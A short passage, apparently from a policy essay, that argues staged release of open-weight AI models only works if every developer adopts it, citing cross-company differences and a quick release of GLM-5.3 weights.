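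Even a careful scheme applies only to the companies that adopt it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. If Mistral and Meta waited for defenders to prepare while a Chinese company published an equally strong model, attackers would use the Chinese model and the delay would protect nobody. Z.ai's limited initial release of GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese companies may accept some staging, but it gave defenders very little time because the weights were free to download before the end of the same month.
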